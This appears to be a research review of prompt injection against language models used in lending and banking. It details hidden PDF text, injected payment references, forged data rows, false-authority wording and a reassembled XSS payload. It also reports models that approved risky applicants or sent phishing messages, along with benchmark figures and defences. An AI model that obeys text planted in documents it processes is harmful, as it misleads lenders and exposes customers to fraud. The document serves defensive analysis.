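| A merchant decides whether to accept a payment | Some honest payments fail and some frauds pass | Only if slight, and if the merchant has agreed to it |
| A comparison site shows a rough chance of approval | Some people see a slightly wrong estimate | Yes, if the lender decides on the exact score |
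| An analyst follows the average over thousands of cases | Most errors cancel out | Yes |

Even the comparison site would probably do better with a few fixed bands, such as "likely" and "unlikely". Bands also hide the exact score, but identical applications always get the same result, and the lender can explain it.

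## How does text from an applicant take over a language-model component?

A language model receives its operator's instructions and an applicant's documents as one sequence of text, and nothing inside the model reliably separates them. The model can therefore follow a sentence hidden in a bank statement as an instruction, or treat it as a fact about the applicant. The damage depends on how the lender uses the model's output. The rest of the scoring system limits what the attacker gains if the model only fills in an income figure, but one hidden sentence may be enough to get a loan approved if the model makes that decision itself.

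### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a lender uses a language model to find an applicant's monthly income. The lender's software writes a prompt with an instruction to report the income, followed by the text of the applicant's bank statement. The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens before it. The word "salary" starts out as the same list of numbers whether the lender or the applicant wrote it.

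Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command separately from the surname, so that the database never runs anything typed into the field. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that language models have no equivalent safeguard. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

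Developers put tags around the parts of a prompt to mark their source, and they train models to give the operator's text priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much these tags matter. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal numbers. They then applied it to a conversation that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave an 85% probability that the reasoning passages were the model's reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when tags marked everything as a user's message, so the writing style outweighed the tags. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern for outside text that sounded like a user's request, and attacks succeeded more often when the text registered more strongly as the user's.

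Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of this design can guarantee the separation. Part of their proof asks how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible judge is wrong 5% of the time. Single words always overlap, because lenders and applicants use the same vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where each word's numbers also reflect its context, the proof simply assumes some overlap. It doesn't apply when separate software outside the model controls the decision, and it gives no estimate of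 how often attacks work.

### Commands and false facts

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, for example in a lender's chat window. An indirect injection arrives in material that the model processes for somebody else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works for the user, and an outside source with no authority over the agent. When an underwriter's AI assistant reads a loan file, the underwriter is the user and the applicant is the outside source. In a banking app, the customer is the user, and the attacker can be anyone able to send that customer a payment.

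The hidden text can be a command (instruction injection) or a false fact (data injection). The best evidence of which kind people use comes from job applications, where, as with loan applications, the applicant writes a document to get past an automated screen. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 real resumes in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the injections contained no command, only material such as extra skills or invented experience.

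A model that ignores every command in a document can still accept a false fact, because the lender uses it to collect facts. A false salary hidden in the file is a forgery much like an edited pay stub, except that an employee who opens the file sees only the true figure.

An attacker can also make false facts look like data the system produced. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email whose body contains what looks like a second email from a trusted sender. An ordinary program would treat all of it as the body of the first email, but language models often accepted the imitation, even when its punctuation didn't match the real format. Similarly, a payment reference might pass for an extra bank statement row that shows a salary deposit.

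### Where outsiders' text gets in

| Text | Who can write it | What the component passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement or payslip | The applicant | An extracted income |
| Free-text note | The applicant or a broker | A risk summary |
| Payment reference | Anyone who sends the applicant money | A payment category, or an answer to an underwriter |
| Merchant name | The merchant | A cleaned-up name or category |
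| Response from an outside service | The service, or whoever supplied its data | A recommendation |
| Invoice | Whoever issued it | An action, such as a transfer |

Figures from a bank statement can have a large effect on a score. In *AI-BAAM*, Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a system that extracts transactions from the statements of small Malaysian businesses, sorts them into categories, and calculates inputs for a default model. Adding these inputs to the application details raised a logistic regression's AUC from 64.7 to 80.6, where 50 is no better than guessing. Their extraction step uses fixed templates, which can't follow instructions, and it was more accurate than the combinations of character recognition and GPT models they tried.

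Payment references are a harder problem than edited files. A friend of the applicant could send a small payment with a chosen reference, which would appear on a genuine statement. Ng and colleagues' system checks for mismatched fonts and other signs of editing, but this statement would have none.

Ordinary text in a payment description can change a model's answer even when it contains no instructions and nobody is attacking the model. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of assistant that mortgage firms have begun to use to answer underwriters' questions about bank statements. They added deposits described only by a sender's name and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models picked 15.7% of deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names.

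Merchant names reach language models in a similar way. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) has models read raw transaction strings and return the merchant's details in fixed fields. If a later step uses those fields to sort spending into rent, groceries or gambling, a misleading name could change an input to the score.

Some text passes through other people before it reaches the model. A prototype at Erste Bank, described in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), checks corporate loan files against the bank's policies and reports exceptions. The bank prepares those files itself, so an outsider's text would reach the model only if the bank included it in the file.

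Injected text can also arrive through outside services, a less obvious route. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) presents an experimental system for small-business insurance that fetches third-party data before it prepares a case for an underwriter. If such a system also read company websites, it could take in injected text from them. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The low rate doesn't mean an insurer's risk is low, because an applicant can write anything on its own company's website.

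When the component can make payments, a false field in a document can directly cause a fraudulent transfer. The payment assistant in *Banking Done Right* (2025) reads the recipient, account number and amount from a bill or invoice and can then make the transfer. A separate check rejects invalid entries, such as a transfer of zero, but an attacker's real account number is a valid entry.

### One hidden sentence, step by step

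Snyk's *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis* demonstrates the whole attack on a mock banking app. Customers upload a financial statement as a PDF, and a language model rates their credit as excellent, fair or poor. Snyk, which sells security software to developers, made two files that look identical on screen, but the second also contains white text on the white background.

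**Text extraction.** The app extracts the PDF's text page by page and joins it into one string. It keeps the characters but drops their colour, so the white text becomes indistinguishable from the rest. Zhang and colleagues list other ways to hide text with the same effect, including tiny print, text outside the page's edges and layers that a viewer doesn't show. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adds file metadata and comment fields.

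The app assembles the prompt from two messages with different role tags. One contains the app's rules, and the other contains the statement, including the hidden text. The rules include instructions to give a poor rating when expenses are high and income is low, and to reply with a single word.

**Model output.** The model rates the first file poor and the second excellent.

The app returns that word as the customer's final credit score. Nothing compares it with the income and expenses in the statement, and a one-word answer gives an employee no reasoning to question.

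The demonstration used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Snyk shows only one result per file and used a setting that makes answers vary between runs. The hidden text combined false facts with a command, so it is unclear which raised the rating.

Newer models still act on invisible text, at least when it looks harmless. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and an invisible sixth in the PDF's text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a hidden request to approve a loan, which is much more suspicious than a request to solve an equation.

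People have also hidden instructions to AI in documents when real decisions were at stake. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a plaintiff used white three-point type in a US court filing to hide instructions for any AI reading it to side with him. The judge revoked his right to file electronically.

### A field, a summary or a decision

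How much harm the same hidden sentence does depends on the component's role. Suppose someone with average income and a debt of x2 = 1 applies to the first two-input lender, which would decline them. The applicant instead declares an income of x1 = 1, barely enough for approval, and uploads a bank statement as proof.

If the component **only fills in a field**, it should report the true income and reveal that the applicant overstated it. A hidden sentence can make it report the higher figure instead, so the lender's check appears to confirm the lie. The attacker still controls only the income figure, because the debt comes from the credit bureau. An applicant with a debt of x2 = 2 would need an income about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which is more likely to prompt a second look. The lender can also add up the deposits in the statement and compare the total with the extracted figure.

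If the component **writes a summary**, the attacker can influence everything the underwriter reads about the file. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) describes a test at the software firm Taktile in which the applicant had a credit score of 520, but a hidden note in the bank statement falsely stated that 520 was an error and 740 was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the false score and recommended approval. When Taktile's software marked the statement as untrusted, the same model recommended denial. The genuine score was still in the application data, so an underwriter who checked the data would have noticed the conflict. A warning left out of the summary would be harder to notice, because nothing would prompt the underwriter to look for it.

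If the component **decides**, as in Snyk's app, the hidden sentence can affect the result directly, with no formula or underwriter in between. Splitting the work between two models doesn't necessarily help. In an experimental loan system described in *Janus* (2026), one model extracts the amount and purpose of the loan, and a second recommends approval or refusal. The second model receives both the extracted fields and the original application text, so an injected sentence can reach it even if the first model extracts everything correctly.

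Automation also repeats the error across applications. Roelofs and colleagues consider a lender that handles 50,000 applications a year for an average of $250,000 each. They assume, without measuring the rate, that injections get 1% of these wrongly approved, and estimate that the lender would lose $8 million to $20 million a year. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng and colleagues point out that financial systems often reuse a model's outputs as later inputs, so the effects of a wrong approval can last beyond the loan.

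### Two tests on banking assistants

Security specialists have shown that payment references can carry injected text into the AI assistants of real banks. Both cases below were controlled demonstrations with no real victims. The assistants answer customers' questions and carry out tasks for them but don't score anyone, so neither test changed a credit decision.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends the target €0.02 and puts the injected text in the payment's description. When the customer later asks the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records and passes them, including the attacker's description, to its language model. In the demonstration, the assistant responded with a phishing message that looked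 like a request from the bank to log in again. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, which would make it far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

bunq already had guardrails against such attacks. A guardrail can easily catch a crude injection, but this one resembled ordinary transaction data and contained no obvious command. A filter that examined the description by itself had little to detect, because the text became harmful only when the assistant used it to answer the customer.

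After bunq changed the assistant, Vissers and Van hamme confirmed with the bank that the attack no longer worked. They don't report how many attempts the attack took or how often it succeeded. Their company, Blue41, sells software that monitors AI agents' behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that guardrails are not enough. The bypass does support that conclusion, at least for the guardrails bunq had at the time.

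Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw at an unnamed bank where the firm has a business account. A tester asked the bank's assistant to add a payee whose name contained web code. The chat page treated the code as part of the page instead of displaying it as text. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a browser runs an outsider's code with the logged-in customer's access. The tester had a first script running within two minutes.

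The attacker could reach another customer by sending a PDF invoice with the code and some instructions in white text. When the customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran in the customer's session. The demonstration script only retrieved the customer's email address, but according to Positive Security, only multi-factor authentication still kept an attacker from emptying the account.

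The testers also tried payment references. In the European SEPA system, these hold at most 140 characters and can't contain the angle brackets that web code normally needs. That restriction would probably have stopped the attack on a conventional web page. The testers got around these limits by replacing the forbidden characters with stand-ins, splitting the text across two one-cent payments, and having the assistant put the code back together.

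The evidence for this second route is weaker than for the PDF. The testers didn't want to send many strange payments through a live banking system, so in their video the customer's question repeats some of the instructions. The video shows the assistant could rebuild the code from the references, but the references alone might not have been enough.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank fixed it two days later by making the chat page display such code as plain text. The bank had at first classified the flaw as affecting only the user's own session. That would be right if customers could only type the code into the chat themselves, but it can also arrive in an invoice from someone else.

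## How often does prompt injection change a score or decision?

In the published test closest to lending, injected text succeeded against AI underwriting agents in about 7% of runs, with rates from zero to 27% depending on the model. On resumes, academic papers and compliance documents, success rates range from near zero to above 90%. Newer models usually resist better, but some still do badly when the attacker rewords the text. None of these figures comes from a lender's live system.

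### Loan files

PIBench tests prompt injection against an agent that reads a loan file and returns a risk score and a recommendation. Taktile, which sells decision software to lenders, published it in June 2026. The benchmark also tests a protective feature of that software, so the firm benefits if unprotected models look weak. Roelofs and colleagues wrote 53 attacks and placed them in free-text notes, application fields, bank statements, spreadsheets, file names and the responses of outside services. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended approval, gave the high-risk applicant a low risk score, or leaked sensitive personal data.

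The results without the protective feature were as follows.

| Models | Average attack success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 (5 models) | 0.4% | 0% (four models) | 1.8% (GPT-5.1) |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 to 4.7 (5 models) | 4.2% | 0% (Opus 4.7) | 9.1% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 (6 models) | 14.7% | 5.5% (3 Flash) | 27.3% (2.5 Flash) |

In PIBench, the provider mattered more than the model's size. No attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, while 10.9% succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Realistic forgeries succeeded in 9.5% of runs and blunt commands in 4.3%. One forgery was a due-diligence report that made an excuse for every bad figure in the file and contained no command. A human underwriter might believe such a report too, so PIBench partly measures ordinary document fraud.

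A perfect result doesn't prove that a model is immune. The published percentages are consistent with 110 runs per model, and a model that fails on 2.7% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 110 independent runs without a failure.

Roelofs and colleagues don't report how the agents rated the high-risk file without an attack. The rate of wrong approvals was probably close to zero, because the applicant in their published example has a credit score of 520, two bankruptcies and no collateral. But such a weak application also makes the attack easier for the models to resist. Injected text might succeed more often for an applicant just below the cut-off, because the rating would need to change much less.

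### How many applicants try it?

A lender's losses also depend on how many applicants attempt prompt injection. The best evidence comes from hiring, where Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in 1% of real resumes. Their main detector looks for text that a person could hardly see, such as type smaller than 4 points or in nearly the same colour as the page, then uses a language model to check whether each suspicious passage is an attempt to manipulate the screening. A slower detector uses a model to compare the page images with the extracted text and find anything that appears only in the text. Manual checks suggest that 86% of the main detector's alarms and 93% of the slower one's were correct.

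In the part of the data that goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Applicants were evidently hiding text before language models became common in hiring, probably to fool software that searched for keywords.

Zhang and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low, although they call it a lower bound. It could be too high because some of the detectors' alarms are false. To look for missed cases, they read 100 resumes that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of about 3%, which would raise the true share of resumes with hidden text to about 4%.

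These figures allow a rough check on Roelofs and colleagues' loss estimate of $8 million to $20 million a year, which assumed 500 wrong approvals. If 1% of that lender's 50,000 applicants planted text and it worked 6.8% of the time, the PIBench average, there would be 34 wrong approvals and a loss of roughly $0.5 million to $1.4 million. Borrowers might try more often than job seekers, since a $250,000 loan is worth more than an interview. But most of the planted text in the resumes was lists of skills, much cruder than the forgeries in PIBench.

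### Ratings of resumes and papers

The resume study measured injection attempts but not their effect. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, measured the effect on 150 job-candidate pairs. Language models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers inserted four kinds of text at four places in the resume and counted an attack as successful if the rating rose.

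Attacks on GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model, succeeded 95% of the time with minimal reasoning before answering and about 21% of the time with high reasoning. Attacks on the older GPT-4o mini succeeded 39% of the time on average, so the newer model was safer only with more reasoning. A lender that turns reasoning down to save money or time could make its system much easier to manipulate.

The content of the injected text mattered just as much. On GPT-4o mini, hidden keywords raised the rating in 6.6% of cases, while a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements raised it in 97.5%. The equivalent in lending would be a false notice that the lender had changed its credit policy.

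Counting any rise in rating can overstate the danger, because a model may rate the same resume differently on a second reading. Mu and colleagues don't report how often ratings rose on a second reading without an attack. The count can also understate the danger, because a candidate who already has the top rating can't rise. A stricter test used 19 pairs that three human reviewers had all rejected. Averaged across the models, 5.3% of these candidates were rated at least a potential match without an attack, and 42.2% were with one. This is better evidence that injections reverse decisions, although the sample is small.

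Other studies define success more strictly. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, studies customers who try to talk service agents into undeserved refunds or billing concessions. Two language models score each reply from 0 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack. A small concession that would count under Mu and colleagues' rule might not count here.

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, measured how far grades moved, not how often. In about 40,000 trials, models graded 144 student and research papers out of 10, with and without a planted command to give full marks. The command raised GPT-4o mini's grades by nearly 2 points on average, but raised those of the three newer model families, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, by only about a quarter of a point. The main exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose grades rose by more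 than a point when a long command appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a long paper.

The average rise in score doesn't show how many decisions would change. An average rise of 2 points could mean that every paper gained 2 points, or that 40% of them gained 5 and the rest gained nothing. If the pass mark were 6, only papers that had originally scored at least 4 would pass in the first case, but papers that had scored as low as 1 could pass in the second.

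The newer models usually didn't follow the planted command, but they mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials, so a lender can't count the model's warnings to estimate how often people attack its system.

### False values in extracted records

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested prompt injection on five models that turned supplier quotes, safety sheets, shipping lists and similar industrial documents into structured records. It is the most relevant test for a lender that uses a language model only to read income from a bank statement. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, with a rate of 73.2% when the injected text was at the end of the prompt and 57.0% when it was inside the document. The lower figure is more relevant to lending, because an applicant usually controls only the document.

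Three small open models released in 2023 and 2024 raised the average, with attack success rates between 84% and 90%. The rate was 56% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 11% for Claude Sonnet. The paper gives the Claude version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, though both date from 2026.

Commands to ignore the original instructions never worked on Claude and worked 30% of the time on GPT-4o. Text that presented a false value as a correction worked 45% of the time on Claude and 100% on GPT-4o. Correcting a value is a normal part of preparing a record, so this kind of text looks much less suspicious than a command to abandon the task. The hidden note about the credit score in PIBench used the same approach.

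The 45% figure may be too high. Watson and colleagues used a program that searched each output for known signs of a successful attack. In one case, Claude recorded the correct price and added a warning that the document had tried to change it to one cent. A text search could count that warning as a successful attack. The researchers also ran the task 150 times without an attack but did not check whether those records were correct, so the study has no baseline error rate.

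Even a false value doesn't always change the decision. Suppose an injection adds one standard deviation to the income that the first two-input lender extracts. If income and debt are unrelated and follow bell curves, this would reverse about half of the lender's refusals. The other refused applicants would still fall below the cut-off because of their debt or very low income. They could inject a larger income, but that might prompt a manual check.

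### Long documents and false authority

The tests described so far use different documents and attacks, so they are a poor guide to progress over time. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of models on the same material. Its four tasks are reviewing papers, screening resumes, reviewing code and summarising emails, each with 100 synthetic documents of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. In the resume task, an attack succeeded if the model declared the candidate qualified, and success depended on the wording of the attack.

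| Model | No attack | Plain command | Several tricks combined | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | 12% | 18% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 5% | 18% | 29% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8% | 58% | 92% | 100% |

In the last column, the text is written as if it came from someone in charge, such as a hiring manager. Each task had 100 documents, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, far too small to explain the jump from 18% to 76%.

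The column without an attack is just as important, because the attack figure alone can make an ineffective attack look fairly successful. In the code-review task, GPT-4o approved 27% of changes when nobody had tampered with them, and also 27% when they contained a plain command to approve.

False authority still worked on the more recent GPT-5.6, which did what the attacker wanted 61% of the time, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack. This is hard to reconcile with PIBench, where its predecessors resisted almost every attack. PIBench also included false claims of authority and found no clear difference between types of attack, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The longer documents may be part of the reason. The type of judgement may matter too, since a model can plausibly call a mediocre candidate qualified, but a credit score of 520 is plainly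 bad. Many loan files fall between these two cases, so a lender can't assume that the low PIBench figures apply to its own applicants.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests assistants that use tools and includes banking tasks. Attackers in these tasks typically want an action, such as a payment to their own account, instead of a better score. Liu and colleagues report a 28% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on AgentDojo, much lower than the same model's rates on resumes. The figure combines the banking tasks with AgentDojo's other settings, so it doesn't show how often an attack would misdirect a payment. A small model may also fail simply because the attacker's task involves several steps. A stronger model would be more capable of completing them, so the low rate is not very reassuring.

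### Results for recent models

AI companies publish the results of their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but failed on 8.5% of indirect ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, failed on 4.8%. Instructions hidden in an applicant's bank statement would be an indirect injection, so the 99.99% figure is a poor measure of the risk to a lender. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.6.

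Digital Applied (2026) reports that on coding tasks, attackers who adapted their text to the model succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% of the time against the Fable 5 generation, which followed in June 2026. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection. Models are clearly improving on these tests, but the tests mostly involve agents that write code or use tools, so the percentages don't measure how often an injection would make a model misjudge a loan. They are also slightly out of date, since OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for Astra's successor in November.

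### One attempt or many

Most of the scoring tests use text that researchers wrote in advance and never adjusted, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure. Liu and colleagues also tested attacks in which a program repeatedly altered the text to make the desired answer more likely. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate on emails from 70% with false authority to 81%, and on code from 87% to 92%. The program needed access to the model's internals, which an attacker can get for an open model but not for a commercial one. Zhang and colleagues found no program-altered text of this kind in the real resumes.

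Low success rates also add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.41% per attempt, 200 attempts have about a 56% chance of at least one success.

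Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the success rate is 1% because one text in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who submits one randomly chosen text 100 times still has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries all 100 texts is certain to succeed.

In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, would have predicted 79% after eight attempts and near-certain success after 200. It was far off because some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others.

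In lending, one attempt can make later ones either less or more likely to succeed. A lender that notices a strange bank statement may block the applicant, which prevents further attempts. But an attacker who finds a text that works can share it with hundreds of other applicants, each of whom needs only one attempt. The attacker may not have to search for that text on the lender's system. If the lender uses a commercial model, anyone can buy access to the same model, write a plausible underwriting prompt and test thousands of variations in private. Some of the texts that work in private will fail because the lender's real prompt is different, but the lender won't see any of the private tests.

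## Which defences limit the harm of an injected instruction?

The most dependable defences restrict what a language model's answer can do, so they still work when the model follows the injected text. Other defences try to stop the model from following it. They block many attacks, often with little downside, but can't guarantee to block them all. Neither kind stops a false income figure that arrives in the field meant for income. A lender can catch that only by comparing the figure with a source the applicant can't edit.

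### Labelling and ranking text by source

The easiest defence is to tell the model which text came from outsiders. In PIBench, Roelofs and colleagues put tags around everything the lender hadn't written and told the models to treat it as data. The average attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 2.3%, and the rate for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 27.3% to 8.2%. The tags caused no false alarms in 400 runs on harmless applications, including one from a firm called Override Construction LLC.

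Tags worked much better against blunt commands than against realistic forgeries. They cut the success rate of blunt commands from 4.3% to 0.2%, but realistic forgeries still succeeded 4.3% of the time. A forged report with no commands is already data, so telling the model to treat it as data changes little.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's ranking puts system messages first, then the application developer's messages, then the user's, and finally the results of tools, such as a program that fetches a document. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

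Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. Suppose a lender tells the model to answer with nothing but a number, and hidden text in a bank statement tells it to recommend approval. No answer satisfies both, so the model should ignore the hidden text. But if the hidden text asks for the number 6,000, that answer satisfies both instructions, so the rule allows it. The lender needs a stricter instruction, such as to report only the income that the listed deposits show.

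To train a model on this rule, Guo and colleagues had a second model write conflicting messages, test them on the first model and revise them. A short program graded each answer. The researchers kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would usually mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. The training raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly 12% of those attacks still worked.

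After the training, the model scored the same on science questions, but its chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes trained instruction rankings as brittle in recent evaluations of commercial models, because a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request.

### Cleaning the text first

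A filter removes suspicious text before it reaches the main model. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to copy a document while leaving out any injected instructions. They made the training examples by inserting commands at the start, middle or end of ordinary texts, and used the original texts as the correct outputs.

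DataFilter also receives the main model's task, which helps it select the commands to keep. An email with a to-do list contains commands that an assistant needs when summarising the email. An early version that didn't receive the task blocked every attack in one benchmark, but it also deleted many harmless sentences.

Wang and colleagues tested the finished filter on AgentDojo, the benchmark for assistants that use tools. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the filter cut the success rate of the strongest standard attack from 42.5% to zero. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 79.4% of ordinary tasks with the filter, down only slightly from 81.4% without it. The filter added about half a second and less than a twentieth of a cent per task. However, when another model repeatedly rewrote the attacks to get past the filter, 83% succeeded.

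Most detectors examine outside text on its own, which may be why bunq's guardrails missed an injection disguised as transaction data. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, present a detector called CAD that also considers the user's request and the surrounding document. It represents each sentence sⱼ by two lists of numbers:

φ(sⱼ) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ)

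Here q is the request, s is the whole document, and φ is a program that turns text into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning. The first list describes the sentence, and the second describes how much the sentence changes the meaning of everything else. A small neural network uses both lists to decide whether to remove the sentence.

The researchers compared CAD with ten other defences, using GPT-4o mini as the assistant. The table shows the results for some of them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. PIGuard is another detector, and Progent restricts which tools the assistant may use. The adaptive attacks come from a program that rewrites its attack text after each failure.

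| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| DataFilter | 56.2% | 22.2% | 40.3% |
| PIGuard | 56.2% | 0% | 56.2% |
| CAD | 56.2% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Progent | 50.0% | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Adaptive evaluations have generally found that defences meant to stop a model from obeying injected text work much less well once attackers can adapt the text to them. CAD held up better than most, but the banking result probably overstates how well it works. Its training data came from examples of AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks, which are also the tasks in this test. The percentages are also consistent with only 16 ordinary banking tasks, which would be too few to reveal a small drop in the share completed. Across all three groups of tasks, CAD reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed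 from 65.8% to 57.6%, and 8.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

Further training on reworded attacks cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but the assistant then completed only 41.7% of its ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with unfamiliar tools and goals, standard CAD let through 8.6% of adaptive attacks and lowered the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 36.7%.

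Removing text is riskier in a bank statement than in an email. A payment's reference and amount are usually on the same row, so a detector that deletes the row also deletes the payment. An applicant could exploit this by writing suspicious text in the references of their own loan repayments. The repayments would then disappear from the version the model reads, and the applicant would seem to have less debt.

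Flagging the row and keeping the amount is therefore safer. For grant applications, Bicakci proposes storing digital fingerprints of both the original file and the cleaned version, and a report of anything suspicious. A lender that did the same could later show what it had removed, and an applicant could dispute the removal.

### Asking several times

Another defence gives the model several chances to answer correctly. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates five answers to the same request, each with a different instruction on how to reason. If the task has a fixed list of possible answers, the system discards any answer not on the list and takes the most common of the rest. For open questions, it groups similar answers, and another model picks the one that best fits the original task.

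On AgentDojo, SecInfer reduced the attack success rate from 21% to 2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 40% to 39%. Its main drawback is the extra computation. In the researchers' timing test on one processor, an answer took 0.61 seconds with SecInfer and 0.09 seconds without it. Running the five attempts in parallel reduced SecInfer's time to 0.22 seconds.

This works when the attacker wants something that plainly isn't an answer to the task, such as a link to a malicious website, but it works badly when the attacker wants a different valid answer. When the real and injected tasks were both to classify a text as positive or negative, SecInfer reduced attack success only from 90% to 79%. Credit decisions have the same problem. If a model must rate an applicant as excellent, fair or poor, an injected "excellent" is a valid answer, so the system has no basis for discarding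 it.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts can make an injected instruction more likely to succeed. If a model follows the hidden text in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts will follow it only about 6% of the time. But if the model follows it in 60% of attempts, the majority will do so about 68% of the time.

### Finding text that people can't see

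A PDF contains a text layer, which software can extract, and instructions for drawing the page. Hidden text is in the text layer but cannot be seen on the drawn page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that compares the two. It searches the text layer for passages that resemble known injections, draws the part of the page where each passage should appear, and reads that image with optical character recognition (OCR). Suspicious words missing from the OCR result were probably hidden.

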